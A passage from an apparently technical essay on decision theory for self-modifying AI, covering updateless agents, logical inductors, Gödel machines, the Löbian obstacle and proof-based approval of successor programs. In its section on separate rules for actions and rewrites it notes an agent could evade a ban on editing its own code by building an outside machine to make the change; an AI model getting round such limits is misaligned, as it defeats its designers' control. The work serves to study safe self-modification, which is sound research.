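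It is also unclear what would count as an observation. An agent that looks at a coin learns one new fact, but thinking shifts many of its beliefs slightly, often without producing a new theorem. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy gives an action for every possible list. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence stating all those prices is much longer than any sentence it prices that day. The inductor thus has no useful probabilities for the observations it needs to weigh against each other.

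If the agent uses a logical inductor, it may even have learned the digit through the traders' calculations, though the digit never appeared on the inductor's list of theorems. Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody can then query the inductor to find what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

*Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to start with less logical knowledge. A universal inductor is like a logical inductor that sees no theorems, and its beliefs are a proper probability distribution over infinite strings of bits. Even so, *Doubts about Updatelessness* shows that a universal inductor that has run for long enough, given a long enough stretch of pi's binary digits, assigns a high probability to the correct value of a distant one. Suppose it gives 0.999 to the correct parity. If the digit is odd, the agent adopts a policy of paying, because the policy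 is worth 99.9 − 0.01 = 99.89; if the digit is even, the agent refuses, because the policy is worth 0.1 − 9.99 = −9.89.

This agent never loses $10, and it may collect $100 whenever the digit is odd. Whether it collects depends on how the predictor works out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. If the predictor changes only the digit it shows the agent, the agent's own calculations still favour "odd" and it would pay. If the predictor also changes the results of those calculations, the agent would conclude that the digit is even and refuse to pay.

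There is no obvious rule for choosing which results to change. Some traders may calculate pi by a standard method, some by random sampling, and some in an encrypted form that the predictor doesn't recognise. Changing every result consistently would eventually mean changing all of mathematics. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, because two agents that behave identically in reality can get different rewards depending on how they do their arithmetic.

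A reply to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* suggests a more definite rule. When the digit is odd, the predictor can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because the condition is false. It could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. But a very short proof that the digit is odd would give both statements short proofs, so the predictor might learn nothing about the agent by comparing them. The rule is more plausible when the digit is much harder to work out than the agent's behaviour.

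### When to act on new information

Demski and colleagues use a variant with a biased coin to show that an updateless agent sometimes ought to act on new evidence. Every bias is equally likely at the start. The predictor tosses the coin several times in front of the agent, then tosses it once more. If the last toss lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, the predictor may pay the agent $100.

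Suppose first that the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the sample tosses it actually saw. If the probability of heads is now h, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, h is 9/10 and paying is worth $1. After nine in nine, h is 10/11 and paying breaks even. After ten in ten, h is 11/12 and the agent should refuse, since paying would lose about 83 cents on average.

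Now suppose that the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the sample tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay even after ten heads. Paying after a particular run of tosses costs it at most $10 times the probability of that run. But if the final toss is tails, which happens half the time, paying after that run raises the chance of receiving the $100 by the probability of the run, so the gain is $50 times that probability.

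UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both cases. It uses the sample tosses when the predictor holds them fixed and ignores them when the predictor averages over them. Each possible observation defines a branch, which is the set of possibilities where the agent makes that observation. More generally, an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated on its observation when its action barely affects the probability of any branch or the payoffs in the other branches.

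This covers most decisions about rewrites. If the agent proves F and no one's payment depends on what it would have done had F been false, it should accept the rewrite and gain 10. *Doubts about Updatelessness* proves that an agent never loses, on average, by looking at information the predictor holds fixed before the agent chooses its policy. In its example, the agent can win $2 or pay $1, and a preliminary bit matches the deciding bit three times in four. Always paying earns 50 cents on average, but paying only when the preliminary bit is favourable earns 62.5 cents.

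The proof assumes logical omniscience, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that learns by computing. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to behave the same way, but nobody has yet shown how to guarantee it.

### Attempts to build a logical prior

An agent can use its early beliefs to choose how it will use its later ones. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, say until day 20, and uses its prices to select a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer, say until day 1,000, and applies the policy to the new prices. If the digit is too hard to compute by day 20, the agent selects a policy of paying and follows it after learning the digit. For the rewrite, it could select the rule "accept if the later price of F is above 0.6".

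The results depend on which day the agent stops. An agent that stops on day 5 will pay even in muggings with easier digits, but its prices may still be nonsense. The post calls the method a dirty trick because it offers no principle for choosing the day. The method also fixes the policy in advance, so the agent can't revise it by thinking harder about which policies are good. It is still the most usable of these proposals, since it needs only an ordinary logical inductor.

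*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* explores another possibility, in which the agent consults a separate theory of what it would have earned by following a different strategy. This assumes a solution to the problem that makes choosing between the $5 and $10 bills hard.

According to Benson-Tilsen, a proper solution would have to provide a "thin prior". This prior must be computable, give sensible estimates of the consequences of different policies, and let the agent learn from the results of computations. The difficult condition is that calculating the prior more precisely must not bring in new logical facts. Otherwise, the prior would change as the agent thought, and the conflict between earlier and later versions would return. Facts that are in the prior from the start don't cause this conflict. The agent would refuse to pay in a mugging that depended on one of them, but it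 would never have wanted to commit to paying.

Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with a "small" prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent works out once and then uses to decide which computations to run next. An agent with a small prior might be stable, but only in the trivial sense that it keeps doing whatever looked best at one moment. Its designers can infer little from this about how it will behave.

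Alex Appel's UDT 1.01 involves a similar idea, in which early beliefs are a procedure that can answer new questions instead of a fixed list of prices. The procedure may think for a time proportional to the length of the question. "The trillionth digit of pi" is quick to say and slow to compute, so the agent treats the digit as unknown and pays. It can work out "the third digit of pi" almost at once, so it keeps its money. (If the predictor writes the position as a row of a billion strokes, the agent gets enough time to compute the digit and refuses, so the wording of the question matters.)

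To answer such questions, Appel restricts the betting market so that a sentence's price can depend only on prices from the same day or earlier, for sentences no longer than it. The agent can then work out any price by solving a finite number of fixed-point problems. But the restriction blocks some useful bets. A trader that notices a mismatch between today's expected utility and a later estimate may be unable to profit from it, because sentences about the later estimate are longer. Beliefs about extremely long sentences also remain unreliable.

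In 2023 Martín Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT for logical facts. Demski and colleagues judge that this version "is not a very good one". It didn't lead to a theorem about when such agents keep their design, and it left open which facts the agent should update on. One of Soto's conditions may still be useful. An agent that believes a general statement should believe each instance at least as strongly, even if the instance is too long for any trader to have considered. For example, if it believes that paying always costs $10, it should be at least as confident that paying costs $10 for any particular digit, even one whose position takes very long to write.

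Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction deals with the missing observations. It starts with a logical inductor Q that already follows the rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not". Sentences that Q's market prices on a given day count as small, and all others as large. Traders don't bet on the large ones, so Eisenstat can choose their probabilities freely without making the market exploitable. The new inductor P copies Q's prices for small sentences, apart from some rounding, and uses large sentences to describe what Q's price list might be tomorrow. Its probabilities must satisfy

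$$P_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_{L} P_{n-1}(Q_n = L)\; L[\phi],$$

where L ranges over the possible price lists for day n and L[φ] is the price of φ on that list.

Suppose that by tomorrow the 90 per cent check will have moved the price of F from 0.7 to either 0.95 or 0.21. Giving the two possible price lists probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34 respectively satisfies the equation. Tomorrow the agent sees which list is correct and updates P on it by Bayes' rule. The price list is therefore the observation that UDT requires, and a policy could be "accept on the first list, refuse on the second".

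The equation also has a useless solution, in which P is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any actual change in the prices would then be an event with probability 0. Even if P gives the lists sensible probabilities, the agent needs to know what would happen if it paid after seeing a particular list. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it would help to combine Soto's condition with a rule that the expectations of A and B add up to that of A + B. The early beliefs that weight the lists may still be poor.

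### How updateless an agent should be

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or drive straight. Suppose an agent gains 10 if only the other driver swerves, loses 100 in a crash, and never gains by swerving. If its early beliefs give the other driver a 95 per cent chance of swerving, committing to drive straight has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. An updateless agent may commit before it has thought carefully about its opponent, for fear that the opponent will commit first, and if both agents reason this way, they crash.

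Yudkowsky objects that updatelessness never requires an agent to avoid information. On his view, an agent learns by reacting to new facts as its past self would have wanted, so a fact can't hurt an agent that reacts well. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that wants to maximise expected value by a given prior. But it argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate more often. This objection is strong for logical facts, because the prior dates from when the agent had barely begun to think.

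*Coherent Care* defends UDT but acknowledges one of its drawbacks. It considers problems in which the agent's probabilities match what really happens, and argues that UDT is optimal on each. But these problems don't supply a prior, so the agent has to bring its own and decide which mathematical truths to include in it. Agents that act on their current beliefs don't need this prior.

The essay also describes, as an unfinished idea, an agent that could reasonably refuse to pay. If the agent cares only about the real world, and treats its uncertainty about which world is real as uncertainty about what it values, it might accept only policies that leave no possible version of itself worse off. Paying costs the version with an even digit $10, so the agent can refuse, even though the other version would gain $100. Such an agent also has no reason to spend $45 on a rewrite.

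A bounded agent can get much of the benefit without a logical prior. It can act on its latest beliefs about F and almost every other logical fact, because nobody rewards it for what it would have done if the fact were false. When it expects a logical mugging, it can commit to paying before it computes the digit, as long as making the commitment costs less than $45. It can't do this if it learns of the offer only after computing the digit. It will then refuse to pay if the digit is even, and a predictor that expects this refusal will give it nothing if the digit is odd.

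## Accepting a rewrite only with a proof

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs about F still has to decide how confident it must be before it changes its program. The strictest rule requires a proof that the change has at least as much expected utility as some default. Under this rule, the agent accepts the new planning routine if it can prove F and otherwise keeps its present program, even if it puts P(F) at 0.99.

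*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 forum post announcing a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, gives the main reason for being so strict. An agent might rewrite itself a great many times, so even a small, separate risk of disaster in each rewrite would build up. Proofs don't add a new risk each time. If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, whether the agent relies on them once or a million times. (Tiling is the persistence of a design because agents that have it don't prefer to change it in themselves or their successors.)

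### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that follows this rule. Its starting program has two parts. One deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting program, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment, and they include the usual laws of arithmetic and probability. The search looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem":

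$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

Here u is expected utility from then on, given the state of the machine and its environment. The time t₁ has to be slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the check finishes too late, the machine doesn't switch. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which allows any change that provably doesn't lower expected utility.

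The machine doesn't have to calculate either side. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to make the change, whatever the exact gain.

The right-hand side covers everything the unmodified machine might go on to do, including finding a better replacement later. Schmidhuber concludes that any switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce something else. This is weaker than it sounds, because a switch can meet that standard even if there is a better program that the search would never find. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but its conclusion requires them to be sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, because a consistent theory can still prove something false.

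To find proofs, the machine runs short programs that write them. Each program w has a probability P(w), and in phase i the machine runs every program with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If a program with probability 1/1,000 needs a million steps to write the proof, it gets them in phase 30, after roughly two billion steps in total. The slowdown for a given program doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, but it can be enormous. The machine may replace this search with a better one if it can prove the replacement is worthwhile.

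### A suggester and a checker

Fallenstein and Soares study a simpler agent of the same kind. After an observation o, it has a default action π_fb(o) from a fallback policy, which might just be to do nothing. A clever component called the suggester, which the designers don't fully trust, may propose another action a. It has to supply a proof, in some formal theory T, that

$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o, \pi_{fb}(o)).$$

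A checker checks whether the proof is valid. If it is, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the default action. Rewriting the program is one of the possible actions.

As long as T is sound, the agent never does worse than the fallback by its own measure of expected utility. Further theorems can't overturn a valid proof, so a bad suggester can only fail to provide good proofs. If the checker accepted probabilities instead, a suggester could report a test that the new planning routine passed and hide one that it failed, even though the hidden result could overturn the estimate.

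### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose action a would install a new agent of this kind, with policy π′, a better suggester and its own fallback π′_fb. The present agent can't predict what the better suggester will propose, so it has to argue in general terms, as the Vingean principle requires.

1. The expected utility of the rewrite is the average of EU′(o′, π′(o′)) over the observations o′ that the successor might make. (This leaves out the chance that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down.)
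2. If the successor always used its fallback, the rewrite would be at least as good as the present agent's default.
3. The successor's code shows that, after any observation, it either uses its fallback or has a proof that its action is at least as good.
4. If it has such a proof, the action really is at least as good.
5. The successor therefore does at least as well as its fallback, so the rewrite is at least as good as the default.

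Designers who think T is sound would find this convincing, since it is the same argument that persuaded them to build the first agent. But the agent has to carry out the argument inside T. Write □_{T′}φ for "the successor's theory T′ proves φ". For the fourth step, T has to prove

$$\Box_{T'}\phi \rightarrow \phi$$

whenever φ is a claim that one of the successor's actions is at least as good as its fallback. If the successor uses the same theory, T has to prove that its own theorems of this kind are true.

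### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency, provided that it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. With ⊥ for a contradiction,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \neg\Box_T\bot, \text{ then } T \vdash \bot.$$

The statement □_T⊥ → ⊥ ("if T proves a contradiction, the contradiction is true") amounts to saying that T is consistent. A theory T that proves □_Tφ → φ for every φ therefore proves its own consistency, and so is inconsistent.

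Löb's theorem, which led the agent choosing between two bills to take the $5, covers each statement separately:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box_T\phi \rightarrow \phi, \text{ then } T \vdash \phi.$$

A theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ. To see why, suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Let L be a sentence that means "if T proves L, then φ". A logician can construct L much as a programmer writes a program that prints its own source code.

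1. If T proved L, it could check the proof and so also prove □L. Since L says that □L implies φ, T could then prove φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ gives □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is just what L says, so T has now proved L.
4. By checking that proof, T also proves □L, and φ follows.

Now let φ be the claim that a given action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. T can prove the fourth step of the agent's argument for every action only if it can prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. The checker would then approve any action, even the most destructive. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, an agent that relies on proof can't, in general, trust the proofs of a successor that uses the same theory.

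Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. If T is ZFC, the checker is safe but the argument fails. Moving a robot's arm can be a problem even if the agent's code stays the same, because the value of the movement depends on what the agent approves afterwards.

The Gödel machine has a further difficulty because it remains a Gödel machine if it makes no change. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unmodified machine might accept a false proof for an action that happens to be the best available. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that any alternative is strictly better than leaving itself alone.

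Some rewrites escape this objection. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its starting program first runs a long set-up phase that earns nothing. The machine can prove that it should start pressing the lever now, since no later choice could earn more than the maximum. The successor is a trivial program that the machine can predict completely. So a proof rule can favour successors that are easy to predict over more capable ones, even though the usual aim of self-improvement is to become more capable.

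The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to F, because if F is true, a long enough list of comparisons would prove it. The obstacle arises when the agent asks whether its successor will approve the right actions.

### The button that nobody presses

Suppose that designers ignore Löb's theorem and give the agent an axiom saying that it can trust its later proofs. The agent's only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and it presses by default. Waiting leaves its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good. By the axiom, such a proof would be correct, so the button would get pressed in either case, and the agent concludes that it can wait.

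The agent therefore waits. At the next step it is in the same position and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete the argument, because it has no axiom that lets it trust later proofs. It finds no proof that waiting is as good as pressing, so it presses the button by default. The Löbian obstacle therefore keeps the agent from waiting forever, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Demski and colleagues note that agents that reason with probabilities avoid the obstacle, but the forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that some of them still never press the button.

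One participant in that discussion finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because it needs an infinite future and many reasoning systems fail in infinite problems. A deadline removes the paradox, and so does impatience. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and 0.99 at the next step, the agent can prove only that waiting is worth at least 0.99, which isn't enough to justify waiting. But the trust axiom is dangerous even for an impatient agent, because by Löb's theorem the agent can use it to prove any claim the axiom covers.

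### Chains of theories

The simplest way round the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axioms □φ → φ, where □ means provable in Tₙ. An agent using T₇ can then trust the proofs of a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another in the same way. Each successor can also prove less, since T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent and T₆ can't. An agent could start with a theory above all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but its first successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, which would allow only n more rewrites.

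Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried reversing the chain, so that each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ and the chain never ends. The obvious version is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that adding one to every index in a T₀ proof gives a T₁ proof, so if T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself.

They repaired the chain by attaching a condition to the trust axioms. Let ψ(n) mean that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if ψ(n) is true. For any particular n, ψ(n) can be checked mechanically, so Tₙ can use the axioms. But Tₙ can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, so it no longer follows in Tₙ that adding one to every index is safe. The resulting theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they aren't sound, because they prove that ZFC contains a contradiction.

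Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Christiano that avoids false theorems by asking for less trust:

$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

PA is Peano arithmetic, and Con(Tₙ₊₁) says that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each theory's definition refers to the next one. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon) presents a proof that a definition of this kind, though it looks circular, picks out exactly one sequence of theories.

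The proof that the theories are consistent begins by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then ψ(n) is false for some first n. For that n, the extra axiom adds nothing, so Tₙ is just PA. The theory before it is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Now suppose T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC could prove that it is, and so could prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so an inconsistency in T₁ would give T₀ a contradiction, and the same argument applies to each theory after that.

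A consistent theory that includes PA can't prove a false Π₁ statement (one of the form "every number passes this check"). If the statement is false, some number fails the check, and PA can verify the failure, so a theory that proved the statement would contradict itself. "The world is still intact at every time t" has this form if a program can compute the state of the world at each time, so an agent using Tₙ can accept a successor's proof in Tₙ₊₁ that an action won't destroy the world. Beyond a certain point, the theories stop getting weaker by a standard measure of logical strength, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. "Someone will press the button at some time" is not a Π₁ statement, so the agent can't use these theories to justify leaving the button for its successors to press.

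Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can often take the required form. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All rewards after the tenth step can then add at most 1/1,024. An action is at least as good as the default if, for every pair of cut-off times, the action's total up to the first cut-off, plus the most that later rewards could add, is at least the default's total up to the second. A program can check each pair, as long as the weights and expected rewards are fractions it can compute.

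*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reviews what is known about sequences of theories in which each proves the next consistent. Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of this kind. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that one can, even if every theory must be sound. But PA can never prove the general statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. An agent can therefore approve its rewrites one at a time, but it can't use PA to prove in advance that the chain of rewrites will always continue.

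Other sequences can pass on trust in Π₂ statements, such as "this program eventually stops on every input". Σ₂ statements have the form "there is an x such that every y passes this check". Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no sequence a program can list can pass on trust in Σ₂ statements if all the Σ₂ theorems of its theories must be true.

We can see why by applying the button example to an endless series of idealised agents. Agent n uses Tₙ and presses the button if and only if Tₙ has no proof that some later agent will press it. Tₙ can prove that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof that a later agent will. If Tₙ also assumes that whatever such a proof concludes is true, it proves that some agent after n presses the button. This holds for every n, so no agent presses the button, and every theory has proved something false. "Some later agent presses the button" is a Σ₂ statement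 here, because it means that there is a later agent for which every possible proof fails to show that a still later agent will press.

### Keeping the same theory

Another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions uses a single theory for every generation. It includes a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the theory leaves open, and its trust axioms are

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box\,\phi(\kappa) \rightarrow \phi(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

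If a successor proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps, provided that κ is above 0. The trust axioms don't cause a contradiction, because they require nothing when κ is 0, and if all the theory's axioms are true when κ is some number n, then so are its theorems, which is what the trust axioms require when κ is n + 1. So κ can be arbitrarily large. But the agent can't prove that κ is above 0, and it isn't clear what κ would stand for in a real agent.

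The obstacle also disappears if the agent has one rule for actions in the world and another for changes to its own code. An action in the world needs a proof that it serves the goal, while a rewrite needs only a proof that the successor will keep following both rules. The parent then doesn't need to know that its successor's proofs are correct. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that an agent has no clear boundary with the world. If the rule prevents it from changing its code directly, it could build a machine that makes the change from outside.

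An agent could also give up some self-knowledge. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a result by Carlson about idealised machines that know only true things. Such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, but it can't also know what that code is. This is little use to an agent that has to read its code to improve it.

### Where proof is worth the cost

Even without the Löbian obstacle, the rule can make an agent forgo large gains. With the original payoffs, an agent that puts P(F) at 0.99 gives up an expected gain of 9.75 when it refuses the rewrite. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and replies that people can't do much about such improvements either. This reply is unconvincing, because people often adopt software after testing it without proving much about it, and later self-improving systems have replaced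 proofs with tests. In the abstract that MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares say real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. They study proof because they consider it the best available formal model of how an agent can reason about a successor in general terms.

A proof is also only as reliable as the model it assumes. Schmidhuber answers doubts about formal proof in an uncertain world by adding axioms for probability and a set of environments that the machine might be in. But if the real environment isn't in that set, the target theorem may be false there. F has the same limitation because it compares plans by some score. If the score leaves out icy roads, a proof of F gives no assurance about driving in winter.

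The best reply is that a rewrite is a change to code, and people can describe code exactly. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* argues that a computer chip is close to deterministic, so a proof about what a program will do on it is much more reliable than a proof about the weather. Hardware sometimes fails, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should prove statements about probabilities instead of certainties. Even so, a description of code and hardware can be wrong in far fewer ways than a model of the outside world.

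*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this idea to programs that modify the interpreter running them. Anyone, including a language model, can propose a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. In the main example, a change must not alter the results of existing programs. The checker admits a change that makes (2 3 4) return the product of the three numbers, 24, because existing programs such as (+ 1 2) still return the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the checker's rules, but only if another checker one level up approves.

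This design doesn't require a checker to prove that its own proofs are reliable, because people decide to trust the small core that verifies them. But the rule in the example would reject a planning routine that found better plans, since its results would differ from the old ones. A self-improving agent would need a rule that allows better results, and it would again need the model of the world to prove that a result is better.

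The stakes should therefore determine whether the agent demands a proof. If the agent would lose 10,000 units instead of 15 when F is false, the break-even probability would rise from 0.6 to about 0.999. An agent will rarely have enough evidence to justify an estimate that high without a proof. Changes to the code that represents the agent's goals could easily be this dangerous, and they are among the cases the forum post is meant to cover. For the planning routine with its original payoffs, the agent would do better to act on a well-founded estimate than to insist on a proof it is unlikely to find.

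## Accepting a rewrite by its expected utility

An agent that acts on estimates instead of proofs has to estimate how well its successor will choose. Suppose the successor will have to pick one of two plans, A and B, each equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, independently of the other. Both values are logical facts that the agent has no time to work out now, but its successor will have time. If the agent rewrites its program so that the successor has to pick A, the expected value is 0.5. If it leaves its program alone, the successor will work out both values and pick the better plan. It will then get 1 unless both plans are worth 0, which has a probability of one quarter, so the expected value of leaving the choice open is 0.75.

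The successor may make mistakes. Let q be the probability that it picks the better plan when the two differ, which they do half the time. Leaving the choice open is then worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times q + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.25 + 0.5q,$$

so the agent should fix the choice in advance only if q is below 0.5. If the successor's calculation also uses up 0.1 units of utility, q has to be above 0.7 for the agent to prefer leaving the choice open. The agent never has to predict which plan its successor will pick, so the calculation respects the Vingean principle. It does need a belief about how well the successor reasons.

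Demski and colleagues define trust in these terms. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, so trust depends on which modifications are available. With q at 0.6, the agent trusts its successor if it can only fix A or fix B. It would stop trusting the successor if it could install a program with q at 0.9 without giving anything up.

An agent has some reason to trust its later self, which will have had longer to think, but it shouldn't always do so. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that an agent's present probability for a statement should equal the probability it expects to have later. The principle is plausible but has many apparent counterexamples, such as an agent that expects a fault to corrupt its memory and so shouldn't defer to what it will believe afterwards. Logical inductors come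 to obey a version of the principle for their own prices, but an agent considering a rewrite also has to judge what its later self will do with those prices.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

A theory that proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" also proves φ. This result, Löb's theorem, was the obstacle for agents that demand proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that agents reasoning with probabilities don't face this obstacle.

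Löb's theorem fails if "the theory proves φ" is replaced with "φ has a probability of at least 0.99". The modified theorem would say that a system certain of "if P(φ) ≥ 0.99, then φ" must also be certain of φ. A contradiction, ⊥, is a counterexample. A system that knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can work out that P(⊥) is below 0.99. It is therefore certain of "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.99, then ⊥", because the condition is false. The modified theorem would then require it to be certain of ⊥ as well. A consistent theory can't make the same argument about provability, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that it doesn't prove ⊥.

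Löb's argument relies on the fact that a theory that proves a sentence L can also prove that it proves L. The corresponding step fails for a system that follows the reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors, because the system knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. If P(L) is at least 0.99, the system can be sure only that P(L) is above some lower figure, such as 0.98999. Let L mean "if P(L) ≥ 0.99, then φ". The argument can then show that φ follows if P(L) is at least, say, 0.99001, but L requires this for 0.99. The system therefore can't conclude that L is true, which the rest of the argument needs.

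Two agents with the same probabilities can therefore trust each other's near-certainties without having to believe everything, but this trust is incomplete. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that an agent certain of its probabilities' coherence must assign probability zero to the claim that the inner reflection principle holds for every sentence.

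### The button again

Escaping Löb's theorem doesn't make the agent's trust well founded. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* uses a reflective oracle to reconstruct the paradox of the button that nobody presses, with probabilities instead of proofs.

Agent i presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If it is certain, it may or may not press the button. Let bᵢ be the probability the oracle assigns to the statement "agent i or a later agent presses the button".

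1. Suppose some bᵢ is below 1.
2. "Agent i + 1 or a later agent presses" can't be more probable than that, so bᵢ₊₁ is also below 1.
3. Agent i is therefore not certain that a later agent will press, so it presses.
4. But then bᵢ is 1, which contradicts the first step.

So every bᵢ must be 1, and every agent is certain that someone will press the button. Yet it may be that none of them does. The program behind bᵢ returns yes if agent i presses or if the program behind bᵢ₊₁ returns yes. That program depends in the same way on the one behind bᵢ₊₂, and the chain never has to reach an agent that presses. The oracle can answer yes about every program without contradicting itself. The post says that the probabilistic logic of Christiano and his co-authors fails in a similar way.

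Benja Fallenstein suggested considering only utility functions for which very late actions make little difference. Such a function is continuous, meaning that a long enough run of early actions determines the utility to within any chosen margin. Impatience, which removed the paradox for agents that rely on proof, makes utility continuous.

### A theorem for logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat proved a positive result with a continuous utility function, which Alex Appel wrote up along with a list of what stands in the way of a better one. On each turn, the agent takes action 0 or action 1, and this continues forever. A known program computes utility from the whole sequence of actions. Write h for the actions so far and "self" for whatever the agent will go on to choose by its own rule. On turn t the agent asks its logical inductor for two expected values and takes action 0 if

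$$\mathbb{E}_t[U(h, 0, \text{self})] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_t[U(h, 1, \text{self})],$$

and action 1 otherwise. The traders see a list of past actions, so they can bet on the right sentences.

With a continuous utility function, later actions matter less and less, so the two sides get closer together. A theorem that the agent's choices are nearly as good as any others would then be true of every agent. Eisenstat therefore rescales utility on each turn, dividing differences in utility by an upper bound on how much the remaining actions can change it.

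The theorem compares the agent with a rival program b that is quick to compute. In the long run, the agent expects to do at least as well by its own rule as by handing control to b for a fixed number of turns c and then taking it back. The proof assumes that what the agent expects from acting by its own rule converges to what it expects from the specific action it will take. For example, if the agent is about to take action 1 and expects 0.7 from it, it must also expect about 0.7 from acting by its own rule. The estimates must converge after every possible sequence of c recent actions, including sequences the agent would never have chosen, and the agent must be able to compute a limit on how slowly they converge.

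For one turn under b, the assumption implies that "I act" is worth about as much as the action the agent will take, and the decision rule implies that this action scores at least as well as b's. The next step is to compare following b for one turn with following it for two. Here ≃ means that the difference between two values goes to zero, ≳ means "at least, apart from such a difference", and a* is the specific action that the agent would take on turn t + 1.

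$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_t[U(h, b_t, \text{self})] &\simeq \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[U(h, b_t, \text{self})]\big]\\
&\simeq \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[U(h, b_t, a^*, \text{self})]\big]\\
&\gtrsim \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[U(h, b_t, b_{t+1}, \text{self})]\big]\\
&\simeq \mathbb{E}_t[U(h, b_t, b_{t+1}, \text{self})]
\end{aligned}$$

1. A logical inductor's estimate today comes to equal what it expects its estimate to be tomorrow.
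2. Tomorrow, "I act" will be worth as much as a*. The agent would be in a position that b put it in, which is why the assumption has to cover runs of actions it didn't choose.
3. Tomorrow's decision rule will pick a* only if it scores at least as well as b's action.
4. The agent turns tomorrow's estimate back into today's, as in the first line.

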